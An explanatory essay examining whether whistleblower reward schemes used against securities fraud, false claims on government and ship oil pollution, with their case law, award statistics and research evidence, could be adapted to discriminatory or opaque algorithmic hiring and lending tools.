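# Whether Whistleblower Rewards Built for Financial Fraud and Pollution Can Work for Algorithmic Harms

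## What whistleblower rewards and algorithmic harms are

A whistleblower reward programme pays people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action, usually with a share of the money the government collects. The best-known programmes are American. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the stock markets, pays for information about securities fraud. A law from the Civil War provides rewards for exposing fraud in public spending, and some environmental laws provide them for reporting illegal pollution. The whistleblower is usually an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or former worker of the organisation at fault.

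Algorithmic harm here means injury from an automated decision system that discriminates, errs systematically or gives the people it affects no way to inspect it. Companies and public bodies use automated decision systems to sort applicants for jobs, loans, housing and benefits. The question is whether rewards could lead people who know that a system does harm to report it, as they have led people to report false accounts.

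### Protection, agency rewards and qui tam suits

Talk of "whistleblower laws" runs together three legal tools that work quite differently.

Anti-retaliation protection forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting, but it doesn't pay workers for the report itself. Under the False Claims Act, the American law on fraud against the federal government, a worker who loses her job for trying to stop a fraud can sue to get it back, along with twice her lost wages as compensation for the punishment. She must show that the law protects what she did, that her employer knew about it, and that it was the reason for the punishment. Brook Jackson's claim failed this test. Ventavia, a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, hired her in September 2020 and fired her about two weeks later, the same day she took her concerns to the drug regulator. A trial judge found that she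 had not adequately alleged either protected conduct or Ventavia's knowledge of it, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim in an opinion by Judge Don Willett (2026), in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson versus Ventavia Research Group*.

With an agency reward, the insider sends in a tip (information about suspected wrongdoing) and the agency handles any investigation and enforcement. The securities chapter of the U.S. Code requires the SEC to pay between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects to people who volunteer "original information", which roughly means facts it did not already have from someone else. The case must bring in more than $1 million in sanctions. An insider who files through a lawyer can stay anonymous until payment. The same provision contains an anti-retaliation rule, so a single statute can supply more than one of the tools.

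In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf in return for a share of the recovery. The name shortens a Latin phrase about someone who sues for the king as well as for himself (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*). Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after complaints that suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Under the current version, the relator gives the government the evidence and files a complaint under seal, so the accused company does not learn of it. The government then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone and stands to receive a larger share.

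The government still owns the claim. Jackson had also brought a qui tam suit over the conduct of the vaccine trials. The government first declined to join, but later intervened and persuaded the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies. Whether Congress may give private people the power to bring such suits is still disputed. A Florida judge held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, and an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2026, according to Littler's *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026).

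### Why governments pay

Outsiders are slow to find fraud, if they find it at all. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them and the SEC 7 per cent. The paper's explanation is that employees learn of fraud more easily, because they come across false entries in their ordinary work, while a regulator or lawyer has to search for them through everything else the company does.

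ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by an association of fraud examiners, similarly found that tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, employees supplied more than half of those tips, and external auditors found only two or three frauds in a hundred. However, these were frauds against the employer, which generally wants to know about them. Where the company itself gains from the wrongdoing, the boss a worker reports it to may be responsible for it. Brookings' *A brief proposal to expand the scope of whistleblower programs* therefore argues that rewards are particularly valuable where a company insider can easily detect a violation and the government cannot.

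Whistleblowers also often face retaliation and lose income. Of the 17 employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82 per cent alleged that they had been pushed out or had seen their duties change. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger set of qui tam suits. By the whistleblowers' own account, firms refrained from retaliation in only 21 per cent of cases, but the lasting loss of income, around 8.6 per cent, was smaller than earlier work had suggested.

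A report mostly benefits the public, but the insider who makes it bears most of the burden. A government that relies on conscience alone will probably receive fewer reports than it would like, and a reward gives the insider some of the benefit. Not every government accepts this reasoning. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive does not require member states to offer rewards.

### A hiring tool that selects fewer women

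Suppose a large employer receives 2,000 applications for its sales jobs, half from men and half from women. It buys a tool from a software vendor that scores each applicant, and it interviews the 200 with the highest scores, 125 men and 75 women. The tool has selected 12.5 per cent of the men and 7.5 per cent of the women. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, which is 0.6 here and would be 1 if the rates were equal.

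The vendor is the developer, which builds the system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. The vendor's engineers know how they built the ranking, the employer's recruitment staff know who got an interview, and applicants know only that nobody called them.

To build the tool, the vendor collected ten years of applications to similar firms as training data, the past examples from which a system learns its rule. Each application has a label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, which here is whether recruiters offered the applicant a job. The software looks for features that were associated with an offer, then scores new applicants by how closely they match those features.

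The vendor wants to predict who will sell well. Nobody has that information for the applicants whom recruiters turned away, so the vendor uses the job offer as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. If those recruiters preferred men, the label reflects that preference. The data can also contain a proxy for sex. Even if the vendor deletes the box for sex from every form, the forms still list dates of employment. More women than men stop work to raise children, so a rule that takes points off for gaps in employment takes more points off women.

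American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination, and the tool could involve either. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It would be disparate treatment if a manager at the vendor had the engineers subtract ten points from every woman's score, or chose the rule about gaps in order to keep mothers out. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever anyone intended. If the rule about gaps slipped in unnoticed, and gaps do not predict how well a person sells, the tool has a disparate impact. The ratio of 0.6 shows that the outcome is unequal but not why, so it does not prove either kind by itself. An insider may be able to explain the cause.

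Some systematic errors are unrelated to sex or race. For example, a hiring tool that reads every two-column CV as a blank page will reject thousands of good applicants, and discrimination law may give them no remedy.

### Discriminatory tools and opaque tools

An employer could publish its whole scoring sheet, including a deduction of five points for each year out of work, and the tool would still discriminate. Another employer might use a secret model that no applicant can examine. That tool would be opaque, but it would be fair, at least between the sexes, if it selected men and women at equal rates and on sound grounds.

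Opacity comes partly from secrecy and partly from complexity. As an example of secrecy, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal describes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) how Diebold, a maker of voting machines, eventually withdrew from North Carolina instead of placing its source code in escrow as state law required. That was worrying even without proof that the machines favoured a candidate. On complexity, Katyal notes that reading a machine-learning system's code explains little unless the reader can also feed in data and watch the results.

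The distinction matters because most rewards are paid out of a sanction (the fine, penalty or repayment that an enforcement action imposes), and a sanction requires a breach of law. Sex discrimination in hiring is a breach, but keeping a scoring formula secret very often is not. Yet secrecy is also a reason to pay insiders, since people seldom complain about a decision they cannot see. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a charge against Facebook, alleging that one of its tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU's lawyer described the difficulty of finding plaintiffs: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

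Katyal proposed whistleblowing as a route to algorithmic accountability because an organisation knows facts about its system that regulators and affected people cannot see, and legislators had already used whistleblower laws against the same problem in corporate fraud. Her proposal relied on legal protection for whistleblowers, and she treated rewards as one existing model among others. She cited a survey experiment by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, who concluded that money may be unnecessary, or may even backfire, where the misconduct already offends people's ethics. Discrimination could well be that kind of misconduct.

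In December 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2021), which oversees consumer lending in the United States, invited engineers and data scientists to report algorithmic discrimination. The bureau was especially interested in mortgage algorithms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Watchdog Seeks Tech Whistleblowers on AI Lending Flaws* (2021).

Most of the argument about AI whistleblowers since then has concerned catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since the start of 2026, protects workers at the largest AI developers who report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Two whistleblower lawyers complained in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that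 this leaves out a lot, including bias in hiring. The ranking tool could reject women for a decade without meeting the definition. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect reports of violations of federal rules, as well as reports of dangers to public safety, public health or national security. A report of discrimination would probably have to qualify as a report of a rule violation. Like the California act, the bill offers protection but no reward.

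Beri and Baker (2026) recommend rewards in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, but the uses they list are domestic AI regulation, export controls on chips and international agreements. They do not list discrimination, though a National Law Review article calling for the Grassley bill includes biased algorithms among AI's dangers, alongside biological and chemical threats.

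### The five links

An insider collects a reward only if five things happen, each depending on the one before.

1. Violation: somebody breaks a law that carries a financial sanction.
2. Knowledge: an insider knows of the breach, or knows the facts that would reveal it.
3. Disclosure: the insider can lawfully hand over evidence, whatever the employment contract and trade-secret law have to say about confidential files.
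4. Verification: an agency can check the tip and turn it into a case that would stand up in court.
5. Payment: the offender pays the sanction, and the insider's share comes out of it.

Few tips lead to an award. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and 47 people received an award, according to Beri and Baker. Awards trail tips by years, so this is not a success rate. The SEC also pays a percentage only of what it has collected, so an insider earns nothing from a fine that a bankrupt company never pays.

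The reward model transfers to algorithmic harms only as far as each link holds, and with the hiring tool every link is in doubt. The rule about employment gaps may be unlawful, depending on whether the employer can justify it. Knowledge of the harm is split between the vendor's engineer, who knows the rule but may never have seen the interview list, and the recruiter, who has the list but has never heard of the rule. The best evidence is a file of other people's job applications, which the engineer and the recruiter may not be free to copy. An agency that receives the file needs staff who can run the hiring software. If the employer pays, the money may go to the women it turned away, leaving no government share from which to pay a whistleblower.

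The first link also distinguishes rewards from protection. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin argues that whistleblower laws have repeatedly helped fill the gap when regulation lags behind an industry. A legislature can protect workers who report dangers that no rule yet covers. But a reward paid out of a penalty cannot fill that gap, because there is no penalty to share until a law makes the tool's use punishable.

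## How rewards work against securities fraud and fraud on governments

Securities law already has the penalties a reward programme needs. A company listed on an American exchange must publish accounts, and the SEC can punish it for false figures in them. Congress added the rewards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis.

### A tip to the SEC

Suppose an accountant at a listed company finds that managers have recorded $40 million of sales to a customer that never ordered anything. She has seen the ledger entries and an email telling a colleague to backdate the contracts.

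To earn a reward, the accountant's original information has to come from her own knowledge or analysis, so forwarding a newspaper article would not count. She must also volunteer it before anyone in authority asks her. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency refuses awards to people who sent in their information only after receiving a request or demand on the same subject, so she would probably be ineligible if she waited for a subpoena.

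The whistleblower files her tip on a standard form, under penalty of perjury. To stay anonymous, she has a lawyer check her identity, submit the form for her and keep a copy she has signed.

The agency then decides whether to investigate. She cannot force it to, or sue in its place. If it does investigate, it can demand the company's bank records and question the supposed customer, and it may need her help for years. In one case, a group of whistleblowers met the enforcement staff many times and helped widen both the investigation and the charges. They shared an award of about $12 million in fiscal year 2025. A tip can also earn an award if it substantially advances an investigation that is already under way.

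If the company settles for $10 million, the payment exceeds the $1 million threshold. Fines, repaid profits and interest all count toward that threshold. The SEC posts a notice of the case, and the accountant has 90 days to claim. Staff compare her claim with the record of the investigation and make a preliminary decision, which she may contest before the commissioners issue a final order. Some claims fail because the investigators never received the tip or didn't use it. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275.

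At 10 to 30 per cent, the accountant's share would be between $1 million and $3 million. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 per cent if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against her. For larger awards, it weighs how significant the information was, how much she helped, and whether she also used the company's internal reporting system. It may pay less if she took part in the fraud, delayed reporting unreasonably or interfered with the internal system. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for culpability.

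The SEC pays her reward from a separate Investor Protection Fund, not from the money returned to cheated investors. Sanctions from other violators supply the fund, which held about $319 million in September 2025. A similar fund could pay an insider in the hiring case even if compensation used up the whole sanction. But a whistleblower still gets nothing if the offender never pays. In September 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time, but it made no payment because it had not collected anything.

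### More awards, fewer cases

The amounts vary a lot from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) put that year's awards at more than $255 million, for 47 people. In 2025 the total dropped to about $60 million, for 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal year 2026. Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become "more stingy".

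A few very large awards can account for much of a year's total, so one year's figure is a poor measure of how the programme is doing, and a few months' figure is a worse one. The advocacy site Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The SEC still made more awards that year than in either of the previous two.

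Enforcement, by contrast, has fallen. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, down from 583 two years earlier (SEC, 2026). Of the 348, 113 were follow-on proceedings, which sought to bar or suspend people based on an earlier conviction or court order. The agency obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but a court treated $235 million of that as already satisfied in a separate case. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes a continued decline, but also reports that the SEC's enforcement leadership says it does not measure success by case counts or dollar totals.

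Awards can rise while enforcement falls because the SEC pays them years after it receives the tips. Someone who received an award in 2026 probably reported when the agency was bringing more cases. Awards over the next few years will come from the cases the SEC brings now, so if it keeps bringing so few, awards will probably fall too, even if the tips are just as good.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, up from about 24,980 the year before. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the 2025 tips and over 14,000 of the 2024 ones. Excluding those two people's tips, the number rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

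### A suit under the False Claims Act

A relator under the False Claims Act depends less on an agency's interest. The act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or knowingly uses a false record to support one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot avoid liability by deliberately not checking its own invoices.

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had reported false diagnosis codes to collect more than they were owed from Medicare, a federal health insurance programme. The court's account of her case, by Judge Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, also explains how such suits work.

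Judges can extend the 60-day seal period for good cause, and they often do. If the government intervenes, it takes primary responsibility for the case. The government declined to intervene in Zafirov's suit, so she pursued it herself, and the two sides litigated for several years.

The government keeps power over a case after declining to intervene, as Jackson found. Willett explained that the government must show good cause to intervene later, and that judges must then give substantial deference to its request to dismiss the suit. A relator can therefore spend years on a case and lose it because the government decides it does not want the claim pursued.

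A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. Suppose a clinic overcharged Medicare by $1,000 on each of 2,000 bills. The loss is $2 million, so triple damages come to $6 million, and the penalties add more than $28 million. Most defendants settle for far less than the maximum. If this clinic settled for $4 million, the relator would receive 15 to 25 per cent ($600,000 to $1 million) if the government had joined the case, or 25 to 30 per cent ($1 million to $1.2 million) if she had pursued it alone.

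Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits under the False Claims Act in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, while the government opened 401 investigations of its own. Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion that year, a single-year record, and more than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. The Justice Department reported these figures in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

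The record is not yet secure. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that about $1.8 billion of the year's total came from just two suits that relators pursued without the government, and that both are on appeal. Without those suits, the total would be about $5 billion. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total also includes large judgments from which the government has not yet recovered anything. The largest is a verdict of about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, over its promotion of HIV drugs.

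Health care accounted for around 84 per cent of the money. Medicare and similar programmes pay too many bills to check the diagnosis behind each one, so they are unusually exposed to false claims and rely unusually heavily on people inside the clinics to report them.

### Do rewards expose or prevent fraud?

Large recoveries don't prove that rewards work, because some relators might have reported the fraud without a reward, and the government might have found some of it anyway. To measure the effect of rewards, researchers need to compare people or companies that faced different rewards.

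Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds in their sample and 14 per cent of the frauds in other industries. A health care fraud is often a fraud on the government, in which case an insider can bring a qui tam suit. The gap fits the idea that people respond to money, but health care differs from other industries in other ways too. A nurse may notice a bill for a treatment that never happened more easily than a bank clerk notices a false valuation, and that alone would raise the employees' share. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody exposed, all at large companies, so it cannot be used to estimate how many stayed hidden in either group.

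Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, whose findings on retaliation came up earlier, also studied what happened when relators could expect to earn more. Federal appeals courts each cover one region of the country, and some of their rulings made qui tam suits more rewarding in their own region. Where the incentives rose, relators filed more suits, the Justice Department investigated for longer, and a larger share of suits ended with the government intervening or the defendant settling. This suggests that the money did not mostly attract opportunists with weak cases.

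This is probably the best evidence against the claim that higher rewards simply bring in more bad tips. But the relators in the study could already sue for a reward, so the results show the effect of raising rewards, and introducing them where none existed might work differently. A settlement also doesn't prove fraud, since an innocent company may pay to end a lawsuit. The government's decision to intervene is better evidence of fraud, because it commits the government's own lawyers to the case.

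Rewards might also prevent fraud, if managers at the accountant's company fear that someone like her will report them. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, looks for this effect. Dodd-Frank applied to every listed company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But some states have their own false claims acts, and state pension funds own shares in many companies. If accounting fraud at a company cost one of those states' pension funds money, an insider might already have been able to claim a reward under the state's act. Dodd-Frank changed less for these companies than for others, so Berger and Lee used them as a partial substitute for an unaffected group.

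After the federal rewards began, accounting fraud fell by roughly 12 to 22 per cent at companies whose insiders became eligible for a reward for the first time, relative to companies whose insiders were already eligible for one. That is a substantial effect for a law that pays only a few dozen people a year. But the estimate depends on the two groups being otherwise comparable, and companies with state pension funds as investors may well differ from those without. Researchers also see only the frauds that somebody catches. Rewards should help to catch more of them, so a fall in known frauds may understate the deterrent effect.

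Dodd-Frank introduced rewards together with new protection against retaliation, and Berger and Lee's comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Some of the managers may have behaved better because their employees had become harder to fire.

Rewards probably bring in useful reports of financial fraud and deter some of it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and none of these studies examined discrimination.

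### Lawyers and motives

Critics of the SEC programme often focus on whistleblowers' lawyers. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), the law professor Alexander Platt argued that the SEC has in effect left private lawyers to do much of the work of sorting tips. The agency receives far more tips than it can investigate, and a submission from an experienced lawyer, sometimes a former SEC official, has a better chance of getting its attention. The lawyer typically takes a percentage of any award. Platt objects that these lawyers do a public job with very little public oversight and have reason to choose clients by the likely payout instead of the harm to investors.

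But someone has to screen the tips, and a lawyer who is paid only if the client wins an award has little reason to submit hopeless ones. Such a lawyer would not have submitted most of the 12,000 tips that came from two people. Insiders also need a lawyer to file anonymously. Much of Platt's complaint is about secrecy, and the SEC could publish more about which lawyers win awards, and on what terms, without ending rewards.

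His point about how lawyers choose clients is harder to answer, and it matters more for algorithmic harms than for fraud. A lawyer paid a percentage of the award will prefer a case about a $50 million accounting fraud to one about a biased hiring tool whose owner might pay a small fine. A reward programme for such tools could therefore attract plenty of tips but few lawyers willing to prepare them.

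British regulators had broader doubts. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told a parliamentary committee that they had seen no empirical evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports. They thought rewards would help only a few people and could undermine companies' internal reporting systems. They also worried about malicious reports, about insiders who might encourage wrongdoing to profit from reporting it, and about whether courts would believe a witness who stood to gain from a conviction.

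Research published after 2014 by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee makes the claim about evidence hard to maintain. SEC rules now also address some of the regulators' worries. A whistleblower can earn a larger share by reporting internally and a smaller one by waiting while the fraud grows. The eight reductions for delay show that the agency applies the rule, but also that some insiders do wait. The regulators were right that few people benefit. A paid witness's credibility is a serious weakness in a case that rests on her word, but much less of one when the company's own ledger proves the fraud.

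Other British authorities have since moved towards rewards. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels to £250,000. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then the new director of the Serious Fraud Office, argued publicly for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme that pays informants between 15 and 30 per cent of the extra tax it collects, in cases that bring in at least £1.5 million. This formula is very close to the American one, and it applies to an offence where the government is the victim and can calculate its loss.

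### The constitutional challenge to qui tam

In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed Zafirov's case on constitutional grounds. The Constitution has special rules for appointing "officers of the United States". Under the Supreme Court's test, an officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. Mizelle held that relators meet both conditions because they enforce federal law in the government's name, and that Zafirov had no right to sue because nobody had appointed her.

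On 1 September 2026, the appeals court reversed that decision. Branch reasoned that a relator's position is temporary because it lasts for only one case. A relator receives no salary, only a single payment if the case succeeds. Nobody else can take over the role, and if the relator dies, their estate continues the claim. The court compared relators to a nineteenth-century surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee as they came in. The Supreme Court had held that the surgeon was not an officer. Because the appeals court decided that relators do not hold a continuing position, it did not need to decide whether they exercise significant authority.

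Two other arguments went back to the trial court. One is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so Congress cannot hand part of it to private people. The other is that the president has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and cannot fulfil it through relators he does not control. Jackson's case partly answers the argument about control, because the government there stopped a suit it did not want.

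The defendants had until 16 October to ask the appeals court for a rehearing and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). No report of either filing had appeared by early December.

The other appeals courts that have considered the question ruled the same way, but the Supreme Court may still disagree. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett found "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits in 2023, but the Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. Challenges are pending in two other appeals courts. In one, Janssen is appealing the huge verdict against it, and the judges sent the case to mediation after hearing argument in March.

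The federal government is defending the suits. It intervened in Zafirov's case to do so, and in March 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to promote meritorious qui tam cases about fraud on benefit programmes, as Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports.

For now, relators can keep suing. If they eventually lose in the Supreme Court, the SEC programme should be safe, because its whistleblowers only supply information and never represent the government in court. A legislature that wanted to reward reports of algorithmic harm could avoid the constitutional dispute by copying the SEC programme, but an insider would then have no way to pursue the case herself if the agency ignored her.

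### Why financial fraud suits rewards

The accountant's evidence is in many ways ideal for a reward programme. Fraud usually causes a financial loss, which the agency or court can use as a starting point for the sanction, and the insider's reward is a percentage of that sanction. The agency or court can therefore calculate the reward without putting a monetary value on an injury to someone's dignity or prospects.

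Fraud also leaves records. To invent $40 million of sales, managers need contracts, ledger entries and a customer's name, and they may need several employees to produce them. If an accountant reports the fraud, an investigator who has never met her can compare the ledger with the bank statements and see that no money arrived. Her tip can therefore lead the SEC to better evidence, and the case may not depend much on whether a jury likes her.

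The sanctions are often large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Even the minimum award in a case that barely passes the SEC's threshold is $100,000, and triple damages can produce a meaningful reward from a fairly modest fraud. But whether such sums make up for a lost career depends on the chance of being paid as well as on the percentage.

Finally, these frauds involve a false statement, such as a company reporting sales that did not happen or a clinic billing for patients it did not treat. Proving that the speaker knew the statement was false can be difficult, but the parties at least agree on what would make it false. By contrast, people disagree about what would make a hiring tool fair.

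Even fraud cases lose this advantage when they depend on judgement, as Jackson's did. A whistleblower will struggle to collect a share of a loss when the supposed victim, the government in Jackson's case, does not accept that it suffered one.

A false statement can create liability even if it isn't about money. The Justice Department recovered over $52 million in fiscal year 2025 from nine cybersecurity settlements, including one with a health benefits administrator that was accused of falsely certifying that it met the government's security requirements. The company became liable because it took public money while vouching for its systems, not because its security was poor. A supplier that falsely vouched for an algorithm's fairness could perhaps become liable in the same way.

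## How rewards work, and fail, against pollution

American prosecutors take a similar approach to oil pollution at sea. When a foreign ship dumps oil, they usually charge the shipping company with keeping a false logbook. A crew member who exposes it can receive up to half of the fine, a larger share than the SEC pays. Someone who reports a factory for illegally polluting the air can receive at most $10,000, and there is little sign that the government ever pays it.

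### The oil record book

Oil and water leak from a ship's engines and collect in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull. Under MARPOL, an international treaty, the crew must run this oily water through a separator before pumping it overboard. They must also note every transfer and disposal in an oil record book, which inspectors check in port.

Some engineers avoid the trouble and expense with a "magic pipe", a detachable pipe or hose that carries the waste past the separator and into the sea. They often use it at night, far from land, and hide it before the ship reaches port. They leave the discharge out of the record book.

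The United States usually can't prosecute the dumping itself. If a ship registered in Malta pumps oil into the middle of the Atlantic, it does so outside American jurisdiction. But the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, the 1980 law that puts MARPOL into effect in the United States, makes it a crime to arrive in an American port without an accurate record book. An engineer who presents a false book in Baltimore commits that crime there, wherever the oil was dumped. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Reaffirms, Expands Vessel Pollution Initiative* (2007), a law firm's account of a talk by prosecutors, says that without the lying, the United States would have no jurisdiction unless the crew had polluted American waters.

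Crews sometimes pollute American waters. In 2021 the Gannet Bulker, a cargo ship registered in the Marshall Islands, discharged about 10,000 gallons of oily water within American jurisdiction, near the mouth of the Mississippi. A crew member reported it to the Coast Guard through social media. A court fined the company $1.75 million in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* (2026).

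### Salvador Lopez and the Aquarosa

In June 2010 Salvador Lopez, an engineer from the Philippines, joined a new cargo ship called the Aquarosa. He earned about $27,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the chief engineer's salary. On board, he saw senior engineers using a magic pipe, and he took about 300 photographs on his phone.

The ship reached Baltimore in February 2011. It had never visited the United States before, so the Coast Guard came aboard to inspect it. Lopez handed the inspectors a note that read "I HAVE SOMETHENG TO TILL YOU BUT SECRET." They found the pipe after he showed them his photographs and the equipment and drew diagrams of how the engineers had used it.

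Lopez also gave investigators a copy of the sounding log, in which the crew recorded how much liquid each tank held. In the US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for Whistleblower Award* (2012), prosecutors called the log critical proof that the record book was false. Suppose such a log shows 20 cubic metres of oily water in a tank at midnight and 5 at dawn, while the record book has no entry for that night. The engineers then have to explain where the other 15 cubic metres went. As with the accountant's ledger, an investigator can check the records without relying on the informant's word.

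The ship's Danish owner and its Greek operator both pleaded guilty to keeping false oil and garbage records, obstructing justice and making false statements. The court fined each company $925,000 for the false records and sent the chief engineer to prison for three months. Each company also had to pay $275,000 to a wildlife foundation, but that money did not count towards the reward.

Prosecutors asked the judge, Marvin Garbis, to give Lopez $925,000, half of the two fines combined. Garbis awarded him $550,000, which was about 30 per cent of the fines and 20 times Lopez's annual pay. He explained in the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Bench Decision Re* (2016) that this was ample to encourage other seafarers, and that only two individuals in 70 earlier cases had received more. Lopez waited more than five years for the final decision, although he received $370,000 of the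 money in the meantime. He said he had been unable to find work since reporting.

Garbis refused to let Lopez's lawyer take 20 per cent of the award. Lopez had handed over the evidence before he met the lawyer, and an appeals court had already warned in another ship case that large legal fees weaken the incentive to report. Unlike many SEC whistleblowers, Lopez didn't need a lawyer to get the government's attention. A note was enough because the inspectors could check the engine room themselves.

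### An award at the judge's discretion

Unlike the SEC's program, the ship-pollution law sets no minimum award. A judge may award anything from nothing to half of the fine, and Congress listed no factors for the judge to consider.

Awards to crew members in 2020 varied widely. After a court fined the owner of the tanker Zao Galaxy $1.65 million, two crew members received $412,500 each, together the maximum of half the fine. In *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. Ltd* (2020), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida awarded Emmanuel Nestal $375,000, half of what prosecutors had requested. Nestal had supplied photographs and videos but had also taken part in at least one of the discharges. In *United States of America v. Chartworld Shipping Corp. et al* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Delaware awarded only $25,000 of a possible $450,000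 to a crew member who had at first given investigators inconsistent answers.

Junior engineers do what the chief engineer tells them, so the people with the best evidence have often taken part in the pollution. It seems reasonable to pay less to someone who helped to pollute or misled investigators, but if judges cut these awards too far, they will discourage the most useful informants from coming forward.

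The judge in Nestal's case also reasoned that Nestal needed less money because the company had promised not to retaliate, but that promise covered only one employer. Prosecutors in the Zao Galaxy case had warned that informants risk being shut out of the whole shipping industry, formally or informally (US Department of Justice, *US Mot. for Statutory Award*, 2021). Anti-retaliation protection is of little use to them because, as the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn pointed out in *Maritime Whistleblowers* (2019), many seafarers come from countries that cannot protect their jobs.

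Informants can at least expect prosecutors to support a generous award. In a letter to Garbis, the US Department of Justice (2016) said that most awards had been the maximum, half of the fine.

### What the ship programme has achieved

The best-known figures come from Kohn's law firm, which studied court files from 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017 and reported the results in Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018). Courts imposed more than $270 million in sanctions and paid over $33 million to 206 whistleblowers (205 in the firm's later material), an average of about $160,000 each.

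Kohn's firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in showing that rewards work. But the parties in Lopez's case separately gave Garbis a list of 70 cases with awards, which prosecutors corrected and extended, so the evidence that courts regularly pay informants doesn't depend on the firm.

The share of cases that began with an insider is less certain. The firm attributed 76 per cent of cases to whistleblowers. In 2012 the trade magazine Maritime Professional cited a Justice Department figure of "over 50 percent" for prosecutions involving oily water separators. Even the lower figure is high compared with the 17 per cent of corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced to employees, though the two studies counted cases differently.

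The $33 million in awards was only about 12 per cent of the sanctions, even though the law allows awards of up to half of a fine. Some cases had no informant, and this law doesn't entitle informants to a share of fines for other crimes, such as obstruction, or of payments to conservation groups.

Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed count since 2017. In *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases*, the shipping journalist Tomer Raanan (2022) cites data from Kohn's firm that put total awards since 1993 at more than $40 million. This suggests that whistleblowers received around $7 million in the five years after the first count. Raanan also reports that the Justice Department had collected more than $750 million in ship-pollution cases since 1989, so the 100 prosecutions probably cover only part of the programme.

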